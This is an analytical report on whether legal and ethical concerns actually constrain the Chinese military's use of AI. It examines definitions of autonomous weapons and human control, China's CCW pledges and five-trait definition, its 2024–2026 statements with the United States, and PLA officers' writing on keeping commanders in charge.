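# Do Ethical and Legal Concerns Shape How the Chinese Military Uses AI? The Evidence

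## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party, serves as China's military. It wants to use artificial intelligence (AI) for many jobs, from sorting satellite images to guiding drones. Chinese officials say that humans will stay in control of these systems and that the PLA will obey the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), the rules on how war may be fought. It is easy to show that officials say this, but much harder to show whether it changes what the PLA builds or does. The answer depends on several terms that people on all sides use loosely.

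### Who commands the PLA, and what it wants from AI

The PLA answers to the Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The commission normally has seven members, but purges removed five of the six men Xi appointed to it in 2022 (Lim, 2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). In late October 2026, the only member besides Xi was still General Zhang Shengmin, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Zhang made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Party control of the army is therefore a current concern for China's top leaders, and it could affect decisions about AI weapons separately from any legal concerns.

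"Intelligentization" is the PLA's name for the AI-based stage of its modernization. In Chinese planning, it follows mechanization, which gave the force engines and armour, and informatization, which connected units through sensors, computers and networks. In practice the stages overlap. The PLA's goal for 2027 is to speed up all three together, according to the US Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). Under the PLA's core operational concept, "Multi-Domain Precision Warfare", commanders would use AI and big data to analyse huge amounts of information, find weak points in the American military system and strike them quickly.

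*PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) found that the PLA debate assumes "human-machine collaborative decision making" will become the norm, with AI and human officers each making up for what the other lacks. This reason for keeping humans involved is about winning, and an officer who cared nothing for the law could still share it. That is one reason why the mere presence of a human is weak evidence of motive.

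### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses essentially this definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that after a person switches the weapon on, its sensors pick up heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it fires when those readings match a stored "target profile", such as the outline of a type of military vehicle. The person does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. Landmines meet the definition, and so do some of the guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship. A drone that only navigates by itself to a target that a human has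 picked does not meet it.

A decision support system is software that sorts data, identifies targets or proposes options for a commander but does not itself fire. It falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. As a result, a government could keep all its promises about autonomous weapons even if its commanders approved machine-generated target lists faster than anyone could check them.

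The usual vocabulary for the human's role speaks of a "loop", meaning the cycle from finding a target to attacking it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces the standard definitions to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon can attack only when a person gives the command.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack by itself, but a person supervises and can override it.
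- With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks with no human input once it is running.

The last two are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. Articles in the PLA's official newspaper use the same three terms, as Lim notes, so Chinese and Western writers at least share the words.

They also share the ambiguity, because whether someone is in the loop depends on which task the loop refers to. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the American military to drop the vocabulary, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when it nears the one ahead. The same driver in the same car is in the loop if the task is driving, but on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance, which the driver only watches the system do. Similarly, a pilot who sends an uncrewed aircraft to attack a group of ships is in the loop if the decision that counts is the order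 to attack, but perhaps out of it if the decision that counts is the choice of ship. DiNapoli also objects that the labels set no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement, so a tired operator with two seconds per target is as much "in the loop" as a careful one with an hour.

Gerald Mako argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China's diplomatic language about weapons staying under human control fits on-the-loop supervision better than a requirement that someone approve every attack. A PLA weapon could therefore pick and strike its own targets while a person supervises, without contradicting what Chinese diplomats say.

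### Three rules that AI weapons must satisfy

Three principles in the law of armed conflict carry most of the weight in arguments about AI weapons.

Distinction means that attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and may target only combatants and military objects. They must also spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender, who may look to a sensor much like a soldier about to shoulder one. The law protects only the soldier who is surrendering.

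Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For example, a commander may be allowed to bomb an ammunition truck on an empty road but might have to leave the same truck alone when it is parked outside a full hospital.

Precautions are the practical steps that people planning or carrying out an attack must take to check the target and keep harm to civilians low. For example, when a bus turns onto a targeted bridge seconds before a missile is due to hit, the operator must divert the missile or call off the attack if that is still possible.

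All three call for judgement about a particular situation, and in the ICRC's view only humans can exercise that judgement and answer for it. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the moment of the strike, so whoever activates it must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it runs, would be lawful. The ICRC thinks this is feasible only under tight limits on targets, place and duration. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds China, also requires an earlier check, called a legal review, of whether each new weapon can be used lawfully at all.

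"Lawful" and "human in the loop" do not mean the same thing, though. The existing rules do not mention autonomous weapons. A ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles, far from any civilian and with a sailor ready to stop it, may well satisfy all three principles even though nobody approves each shot. An operator who approves fifty strikes without looking at the pictures is in the loop but is probably breaching the duty to take precautions. Human control is therefore only weak evidence that a military respects the law, and its absence does not prove that the military disregards the law.

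### What it means for a concern to shape practice

A legal or ethical concern shapes practice only if the PLA would have built, bought, taught or fielded something different without it.

A concern shapes how a military uses AI if the military would have acted differently without it, whether or not the people voicing it are sincere. Suppose engineers give a drone an automatic firing mode, a military lawyer objects, and the version that reaches the troops lacks that mode. In that case, the concern made a difference. Now suppose the engineers left the mode out because their software kept mistaking tractors for tanks, and a spokesman later presented the result as a humane choice. Even if the spokesman was sincere, the concern had no effect, because the engineers would have left the mode out anyway.

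The standard is deliberately high, because under a lower one any pledge would count as influence, and so would any weapon with an "approve" button. Changes short of a ban can still meet it, such as a shorter list of permitted targets, a delay while lawyers examine a system, or an extra week of training for drone crews, provided that ethical or legal concerns caused them.

Outsiders can't observe what the PLA would have decided without ethical or legal concerns, so they have to look for evidence that those concerns influenced its decisions. The best evidence would be a documented change of course made for a stated legal reason. The next best is restraint that gives up a military advantage, such as speed or range, and that no other motive explains as well. Even this second kind is rare in open sources, and Chinese military decision-making is so secretive that SWP's *The Transformation of the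 Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a German institute's study of PLA reform, offers only an approximate answer to its main question.

### Four reasons to make a drone wait

Software on a PLA drone might mark a vehicle on a road as a missile launcher and send the image to an operator. The drone would fire only if the operator approved. The PLA might want the drone to work this way for at least four reasons.

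One reason to keep a human operator is legal and ethical restraint. The operator is there to notice civilians near a target, such as a family standing beside a launcher, and to be someone a court could hold responsible. Chinese lawyers make this case. *Legal regulation of AI weapons under international humanitarian law*, an ICRC blog post that offers a Chinese perspective, argues that AI weapons can hardly recognize whether a person is still willing to fight, and that humans must not use a machine's error to evade responsibility. According to the post, many Chinese researchers would place that responsibility mainly on the weapon's users.

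A commander who distrusts the technology would want the same button, even with no concern for civilians. The "launcher" could be a decoy or one of the PLA's own trucks, and firing at it would waste a missile. DT Next, an Indian news outlet, reported on a Chinese military article that listed AI's inability to reflect on its own actions as a weakness, whereas human commanders can refine a plan as circumstances change.

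The third reason is Party command over the army. The Party wants every use of force to go through officers whom it appoints and can punish, and a weapon that determines when to fire weakens that control. This motive is hard to separate from the first because both are expressed in terms of responsibility. As Lim points out, professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the Chinese military, so an article that defends the commander's authority in purely operational terms can still support Party control.

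Finally, the PLA may keep humans in control to protect China's image abroad. A drone that waits for human approval before firing helps Chinese diplomats present their country as a responsible power and press rivals to show similar restraint. Mako interprets China's position in the UN arms talks partly this way, since it lets Beijing voice humanitarian principles while keeping room for supervised autonomy. This motive is hard to classify under the test. If fear of foreign criticism led the PLA to remove an automatic firing mode, legal and ethical concerns would have changed a weapon, but they would be other people's concerns. The effect would be real but more fragile, because it would last only while others were watching and the PLA cared what they thought.

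The four reasons can all be true at once, and we can't tell from a photograph of the drone which of them apply. But they have different implications when conditions change. If the software became more reliable than the operators, distrust would no longer justify the wait, while the other three reasons still might. Far out at sea, with no civilians near, the legal reason for approving each shot at an enemy warship is weaker, but the Party's reason may be stronger, because that shot could start a war. If image were the main motive, we would expect the approval step to appear in speeches and at arms fairs, and to matter less in the settings that troops use when the radio link fails. These tendencies aren't proof, but they suggest examining what happens to human control when keeping it is a serious disadvantage, or when nobody outside can see it.

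### What strong evidence would look like

The open evidence comes in six kinds, starting with the most public.

Official pledges are the easiest evidence to find and the easiest to produce. A pledge would be strong evidence if it precisely ruled out something the PLA was known to want, preferably with a way for others to check compliance. Officers' writing better reflects thinking inside the PLA. Strong evidence there would be an author arguing that the PLA should give up or limit a useful capability because the law requires it, followed by some sign in doctrine or regulations that the PLA accepted the argument. General praise for human judgement would not be enough, because all four explanations predict it.

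A record of a weapon that reviewers rejected or sent back for changes would be strong evidence that legal reviews affect decisions. Proof that a review office exists would show only that the military has the capacity to conduct reviews. For legal training and legal advisers, similarly strong evidence would be an exercise in which a lawyer's objection stopped or changed a strike and the commander was graded on how he handled it. Lectures on the Geneva Conventions would be much weaker evidence.

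Procurement documents are valuable evidence because the PLA writes them to get equipment, not to impress foreigners. The main type is the request for proposal, a published notice in which a PLA unit describes what it wants to buy and invites bids. A request that required bidders to build in protection for civilians would be strong evidence that legal concerns had reached the people who spend the money. It would not show that the PLA had fielded the resulting system. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that most of the AI requests it studied had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes and experiments.

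The last kind of evidence is the design of known weapons. In principle it matters most, because a weapon's software either lets it fire without human approval or does not. The PLA has not fought a war in decades, so outsiders have no record of its strikes and must rely on parades, tests, sales brochures and exports. The most persuasive evidence would be a limit that makes a weapon less effective, that troops cannot simply switch off, and that its designers justify on legal grounds.

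## What Chinese officials have pledged about military AI

Chinese diplomats have made many of their promises about AI weapons in Geneva. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They still disagree about how to define a "lethal autonomous weapons system", their term for the weapons they might ban. Much of what China has promised depends on its own definition of that term.

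### An early call for a ban, on use only

In December 2016 China supported a legally binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapons and urged caution to prevent harm to civilians, according to *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*, an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents. On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners welcomed this and, in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2018), added China, Austria, Colombia and Djibouti to their list of countries calling for a ban, bringing the total to 26. China stood out among the major military powers, since the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel all rejected a ban.

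China told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) that it wanted to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons, but not their development or production. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms (Kania, 2018, *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). The two announcements don't strictly contradict each other, since a country can build a weapon and promise never to use it, but it could abandon that promise as soon as a war began.

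Kania also compared China's papers over time and found that the April 2018 paper, published a few days before the call for a ban, dropped the support for a binding protocol that China had expressed in 2016. The paper also defined lethal autonomous weapons by five traits that very few weapons would have, so a ban using that definition would cover almost nothing.

### Human control as a rule for all countries

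China made its broadest promises in December 2021. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) says that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control" and that countries must make efforts to ensure that humans can suspend them at any time. It also says that humans should keep final responsibility, operators should be trained, new weapons should comply with the law of armed conflict, and countries should avoid the premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences.

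The paper mostly lists things that "countries need to" do, and it includes China only by implication. It seems fair to hold China to the list, because it would be odd for a government to urge a rule on everyone else and then claim an exemption. But the paper doesn't describe what the PLA does, and it gives no plan for how the PLA would carry out the list.

The wording is also vaguest in the parts that could most constrain a commander. Countries must build in "necessary" human-machine interaction, taking into account the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics. A commander facing heavy radio jamming could argue that very little interaction is necessary. The officials also did not define which weapon systems are "relevant". The line about suspension is the most useful to an outsider, because a weapon either has a way for someone to stop it or does not, but even here the officials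 asked only for "efforts".

A later submission to the UN, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), omits that line. In it, officials repeated that humans must control the weapons and bear final responsibility, and they promoted a "people-centered approach" to military AI. They also referred approvingly to the 2021 paper, so they were probably not retracting anything. Still, they kept the general principle without the part that someone could check on an actual weapon. They left each country to develop its own laws and ethical guidelines according to its national conditions.

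### Five traits, all at once

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the best-known Chinese text on the subject, proposes that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. A weapon is clearly unacceptable only if it has all five traits from 2018.

An example shows how much this leaves out. A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. Suppose the PLA had one for hunting radar trucks. A crew launches it towards a stretch of countryside ten kilometres across. Its software compares camera images with a stored profile of a radar truck, and it attacks the first match without human approval. The crew can call it back by radio until it dives.

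Under the ICRC's definition this is an autonomous weapon. It would also fit the PLA's own 2011 dictionary of military terms, in which, as Kania reported, an "artificial intelligence weapon" is one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. China's five traits give a different result:

- Lethality means that the weapon carries enough explosive, or some other sufficient means, to kill. The munition has this trait.
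- Autonomy means that no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out the task. This one is debatable. The crew chose the search area and could have recalled the munition, but nobody did anything between the launch and the explosion.
- Impossibility of termination means that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. The munition lacks this trait, because the crew can recall it.
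- Indiscriminate killing means that the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. The munition lacks this trait too. It might mistake a farmer's truck for a radar truck, but a weapon that chooses badly is still choosing.
- Evolution means that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect. The munition's software stays the same throughout the flight, so it lacks this trait as well.

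The recall button alone keeps the munition outside the ban. Even without the button, the munition would fall outside it because it neither learns nor attacks everything it sees. The ban would apply only if engineers made the munition impossible to stop, as likely to hit the PLA's own trucks as the enemy's, and able to change its own behaviour in unexpected ways. It is hard to imagine a commander asking for such a weapon. The PLA would give up very little by promising not to use one, so the promise is poor evidence of restraint.

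The rules for the acceptable class are stricter. Humans must always control these weapons and be able to suspend them at any time, and the weapons must comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. A munition with no recall button would fail that standard, but it would not be "unacceptable" either, because it lacks at least two of the five traits. The Chinese proposal has no rule for weapons that fall between the two classes. It also does not specify whether a recall button must still work in battle, when the enemy may jam the radio.

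China's diplomats defended such a narrow ban in the 2022 paper, arguing that an attack has several stages and that automating some of them doesn't necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate. A drone that only gathers intelligence, for example, raises no humanitarian concern even if it flies itself. A general ban could therefore take away legitimate means of defence. This is a reasonable argument against banning all autonomy, but it doesn't justify requiring that a weapon that selects and kills people without supervision also be unstoppable, indiscriminate and self-improving before states prohibit it.

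The diplomats may have meant the list as an opening offer, since they introduced the five basic characteristics with the words "but not limited to" and encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. But if a weapon had to have every trait on the list to be banned, adding more traits would make the ban narrower. According to Gerald Mako's Lieber Institute article, China kept the same cumulative threshold through the 2025 sessions of the CCW's expert group.

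In interviews for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023), Chinese delegates said they did not think the definition was narrow. According to a passage from the study, quoted in the online post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they expected rapid progress to produce weapons with no human oversight soon, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. If they were right, the second trait would become common, but the other traits would still exclude most of those weapons.

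China's proposal differs most from a European one from the same year in how it treats weapons that humans cannot stop. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* describes the European proposal, in which Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden also suggested banning some weapons and regulating the rest. Their ban would cover lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It might cover a munition that nobody could supervise or recall, even if it could not learn and did not kill at random. The same munition with a working recall button would probably escape the European ban too and be regulated instead.

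### Nuclear weapons and the 2024 statement

China's most specific pledge concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

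Pekingnology's side-by-side comparison, *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, confirms that both governments published the nuclear sentence. Only the American text adds that the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The omission is strange because Chinese officials had used almost the same phrase in their own 2021 paper. They may have just been shortening their summary. They may also have preferred recommending prudence to all countries to recording it as something Xi had agreed with an American president.

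The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, pointed to earlier reports that the United States had pushed a reluctant China towards the nuclear statement, and noted that China put it in the last sentence of the main body of its account. Reluctance would make the pledge count for slightly more as evidence, since governments don't usually resist making statements that don't constrain them. But the pledge fits the Party's desire to control the army at least as well as it fits humanitarian concern, because the Party has strong reason to keep a machine from deciding to launch its nuclear missiles. The pledge also covers only the decision to launch, so China could still use AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response.

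### What Beijing and Washington said in 2026

On 11 March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, said that humans must come first in military uses of AI and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. He was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang also warned against letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and against giving algorithms power over life and death, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (*Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026).

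The warning about war decisions is broader than anything in the five traits, because it could also apply to decision support systems. Taking it seriously would require the PLA to limit how much commanders rely on such software. But Jiang was criticizing the United States. He did not say what counts as "excessively" and, in Xinhua's report, announced no rule for Chinese commanders. Concern for China's image is enough to explain the statement, whatever Jiang believes.

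During Xi's state visit to the United States in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. These arrangements could help prevent misunderstandings, but they do not limit any weapons.

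Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but their governments described the talks differently. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's own proposal, with no mention of weapons, the military or an agreement on either.

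Bessent's version is itself unclear. In the same interview, he referred to "any military decisions", then "major military actions", and then the launch of a major military operation. The broadest wording would require a person to take part in every strike, while the narrowest would let a general approve an offensive and leave thousands of individual attacks to machines. The loitering munition would satisfy either wording if choosing its search area and launching it counts as being "involved". Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. For now, it is safer to treat the Shenzhen pledge as an American description of a conversation than as a Chinese commitment.

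### Votes and negotiations

China could show support for binding limits on its own weapons by voting for them, but it has usually avoided voting for or against. On 6 November 2025 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution calling for states to complete the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons before the CCW's review conference a year later. According to the Lieber Institute article, 156 states voted in favour. The United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained.

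The abstention matches what Chinese diplomats say about a treaty. They support a binding agreement, but only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope. They had repeated this position to the same committee in October 2025. Settling definitions first is reasonable, but it also lets China delay negotiations for as long as the definitions are in dispute, and China's five traits are part of that dispute.

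Later that month, China's *Working paper* (2025) described the CCW as the most appropriate forum for the subject and stressed the need for consensus. China asked for a balance between "legitimate military security needs" and humanitarian concerns, and hoped for substantive progress "as soon as possible". Because the CCW works by consensus, progress there requires the consent of Russia, the United States and China itself.

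The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the proposed protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts on the last night. At about 2 a.m., the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by 3:30 a.m. that phrase was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". The conference finally decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status for later.

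Løvold and the activists in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blame Russia and the United States. Neither account describes China as blocking the text or fighting for it. This is less reassuring than it looks, because a government that supports a treaty only in principle has no need to object when another country is already doing so. China's position went untested because Russia did not give way. If it had, China would have had to accept negotiations or oppose them openly.

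China has endorsed one of the three voluntary declarations from international summits on responsible military AI, the 2023 statement from The Hague. It did not endorse the 2024 statement from Seoul, which more than 60 countries signed, including the United States. In February 2026, at the third summit, in Spain, China again declined to sign. So did the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The non-binding declaration from Spain drew on an expert report that called for compliance with international law and for human responsibility throughout a system's life, both of which China's own papers also recommend. China may have declined because it prefers UN forums, or because it disliked something else in the text.

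### Is the ambiguity deliberate?

Kania argued in 2018 that China might be keeping its position on autonomous weapons vague on purpose. It could then sound sympathetic to a ban while remaining free to develop the weapons, and put pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion has more influence over the military. Kania connected this to the PLA's idea of "legal warfare", which treats international law more as a tool to use against opponents than as a limit on one's own conduct. Even if the law left China free to use fully autonomous weapons, Kania thought the PLA unlikely to release them on the battlefield, because its commanders value centralized control and hesitate to trust even their own subordinates with much freedom.

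Ellis (2026) makes a more recent case that China's ambiguity is deliberate in *Silver Tongued*, a master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taiwan. Ellis coded 31 documents line by line, 15 for international audiences and 16 for domestic ones, to compare their legal, ethical and strategic arguments. Ellis concluded that China tailors its language to each audience as an "intentional hedging strategy", which lets it show commitment to regulation abroad while staying free to govern these weapons on its own terms at home.

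The comparison is valuable because most outsiders read only the diplomatic papers. It is harder to show from the texts alone that the contrast is intentional. A diplomat in Geneva and an officer writing for a military newspaper have different jobs and would probably write differently even without coordination. Human control is also a theme in both sets of documents, so the contrast isn't simply between restraint abroad and enthusiasm at home.

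Qiao-Franco and Bode agree that China supports a ban while promoting a narrow understanding of the weapons it would cover, one meant to leave out uses of AI that China considers beneficial. But they explain this ambivalence without assuming an overall plan, attributing it to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy that push China's position in different directions.

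If China's position reflected competing interests, it should shift as one or another gains influence, and it did shift between 2016 and 2018. If the ambiguity were a strategy, the definition should stay narrow even as weapons improve and other states complain, and it has stayed narrow since 2018. This slightly favours the strategic explanation, though officials in any ministry will also reuse an old text because nobody has authorized a new one.

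Defenders of China can reply that other major powers keep their options open too. The Lieber Institute article, though otherwise critical of Beijing, accepts that these powers share little about the autonomous weapons they are building and want to preserve the same flexibility. China abstained on the resolution, while the United States and Russia voted against it. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who said in a 2023 UN debate that many delegations put human control first but Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". He also cites a January 2026 Pentagon memo about eliminating bureaucratic barriers to military AI.

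This is a good argument against the view that China is unusually cynical, but it doesn't make China's pledges more informative. Washington and Moscow make their positions clear when they vote no, but China attaches conditions to its support, so other governments have to guess whether it would ever consider those conditions met.

### What the pledges are good for

These papers and statements don't identify any weapon that the PLA changed, delayed or gave up. They do give outsiders a standard to hold China to, and some of the useful parts are less well known. For example, a loitering munition that kept searching for targets after its crew lost the radio link would not break the ban that China proposed in 2022, but it would be very hard to reconcile with the 2021 call for humans to be able to suspend such weapons at any time. Sending crews to war without proper training, or holding no officer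 responsible for an accident, would also fall short of what China has asked of every country. To find out whether any of this happens, outsiders have to look at how the PLA trains its people and what its weapons do when the link fails.

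## What Chinese officers write about keeping humans in command

PLA officers write a great deal about AI, mostly in Chinese and for one another. They publish in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, and in journals run by military universities and research institutes. Officers who tell other officers to keep a human in charge usually have to give a reason, while diplomats can promise human control without explaining why a commander would want it. The officers' reasons are some of the best public evidence of motive.

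PLA authors often raise ethical concerns about military AI indirectly. In *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, a review of the few PLA texts on the subject, Metcalf (2022) explains that they avoid recommending policy because that is the Party's job. An author worried about who would answer for an autonomous weapon's mistakes may instead summarize Western scholars who share that concern. When scientists at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote about the ethics of such weapons in 2021, they cited only foreign publications.

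### A message that grew with the subject

Lim collected more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026, then narrowed them to about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. The number of articles that explicitly gave a human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

Most of this growth reflects an overall increase in articles about military AI. The number of articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, or 2.6 times. If articles with the message about commanders had increased at the same rate, there would have been about 117 in 2025. The overall increase therefore accounts for 72 of the 108 extra articles, or two-thirds. Articles linking AI to command are arguably a better comparison, and Lim says their number roughly tripled, which would account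 for more than four-fifths of the growth.

Dividing one count by the other suggests that the share of AI articles with the message rose from about 4.7% to 6.1%. These percentages are rough because Lim does not say whether the larger count includes every article in the smaller one. The larger count covers any article that mentions AI or unmanned systems, even in passing, while the smaller one comes from articles about AI and command. The editors kept printing the message as they printed more about AI, but the figures don't show that the PLA became three times as concerned about human control.

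Lim searched the full text for combinations of terms and nearby phrases, without sorting the articles by hand or using a trained classifier. An article counted if it explicitly gave a human the final decision or responsibility, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Lim warns that the results show how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way and do not replace a close reading of each article. For example, the search might have picked up an article that described an American drone as having a human in the loop, and missed one that defended human command in unusual words.

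Nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without authorization, so Lim doesn't claim to know what individual officers believe. The counts show that the PLA has approved the same position many times and has not withdrawn it.

### Who the commander answers to

According to Lim, these articles usually justify keeping humans in command by arguing that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. This may sometimes be a legal argument, about an officer's responsibility to a court for an unlawful strike. But the same words could also refer to responsibility to a superior for a lost battle, or to the Party for a war it did not want, since these also require a human to blame.

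Lim found that operational language, about commanders, battlefields and the chain of command, outnumbered the language of Party control by well over 20 to one. Lim cautions that this measures only how writers argue for human command, so it doesn't rule out Party control as a motive. The ratio also excludes appeals to the law of armed conflict or the safety of civilians, and Lim doesn't report how many articles use them to defend human command.

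None of the texts on AI ethics that Metcalf examined discussed the Party. They covered accountability, civilian deaths and the law of war, much as Western texts do. The omission is similarly puzzling because the PLA treats military ethics as a political matter under the Party's guidance, with roots in Marxism and the thought of Xi Jinping. Since 2017 the Party has told soldiers to "Follow the Party! Fight to win! Forge exemplary conduct!" If ethical conduct means following the Party, a weapon that the Party can't control is an ethical problem even if it never hurts a civilian.

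Metcalf suggests that the Party's role may be too obvious to need stating. This is plausible but hard to test, because the texts would look the same if the writers had borrowed the framework of the foreign work they were reading. *PLA Daily* writes openly about Party control in other contexts. The Jamestown Foundation's *Political Purification and Strategic Realignment in the PLA* reports that, after a round of dismissals in October 2025, the newspaper ran an article telling the PLA to see itself as the army of the people and the Party.

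Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in more technical writing. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, they reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025, and found none specifically about making AI "politically reliable". Civilian authorities in China, by contrast, have regulated AI-generated content, with penalties for output that defames the PLA. Wang and colleagues think the PLA may assume that any system it uses is already politically reliable.

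Some PLA writings warn that AI errors could create a "Tacitus Trap", according to *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026). Chinese writers use the term for a situation in which a government has lost so much credibility that nobody believes it even when it tells the truth. In the military version, an AI system repeatedly makes mistakes that nobody can explain, troops stop trusting decisions made with its help, and the commander's authority suffers. The warning partly reflects distrust of the technology, but also a worry about obedience, on which Party command depends.

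### Doubts about the machines

Chinese specialists expressed strong doubts about military AI well before the current generation of models. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET study by Bresnick (2024), draws on 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on 59 that discuss obstacles to using AI. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16. Most of the rest came from civilian universities or listed no affiliation.

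Their complaints were practical:

- Nobody could explain how an AI system had arrived at its recommendation, so commanders might not trust it.
- Systems could fail when the battlefield differed from their training data, or when an enemy fed them deceptive inputs.
- China had not fought a war in over four decades, so it had little combat data to train on, and its exercises lacked the intensity of real fighting.
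- Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy added that some military data was still on paper.

Some of these articles did raise concerns about civilians, such as that AI could not make value judgements or tell combatants from non-combatants. But Bresnick reports the fear of civilian deaths alongside fears of hitting friendly forces, starting or escalating a war, and fighting less effectively. Mistaking a bus for a troop carrier is a legal problem and also wastes a missile, so the complaint alone doesn't show whether a writer is worried about the law or about military effectiveness.

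Bresnick's report focuses on technological worries because it set out to study technological barriers. It also describes the AI of 2020 to 2022. The complaint that AI cannot handle abstract concepts is now largely outdated, but the complaints about data and opacity remain more relevant. In the articles from 2024 and 2025, Wang and colleagues found continued concern about scarce data and AI "hallucinations", false output that a system presents as fact. PLA researchers also feared errors so unlike human ones that users would not think to look for them.

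The two studies differ on escalation. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought that emerging technologies could upset the balance between nuclear powers, whereas Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or loss of control over AI. The choice of articles probably explains this difference better than fading interest in the risks does. Bresnick searched for AI together with terms such as "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", while Wang and colleagues relied heavily on engineering journals. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), a policy brief on AI and nuclear weapons, still describes Chinese analysts who fear that AI will leave less time for nuclear decisions and make the other side's actions harder to predict.

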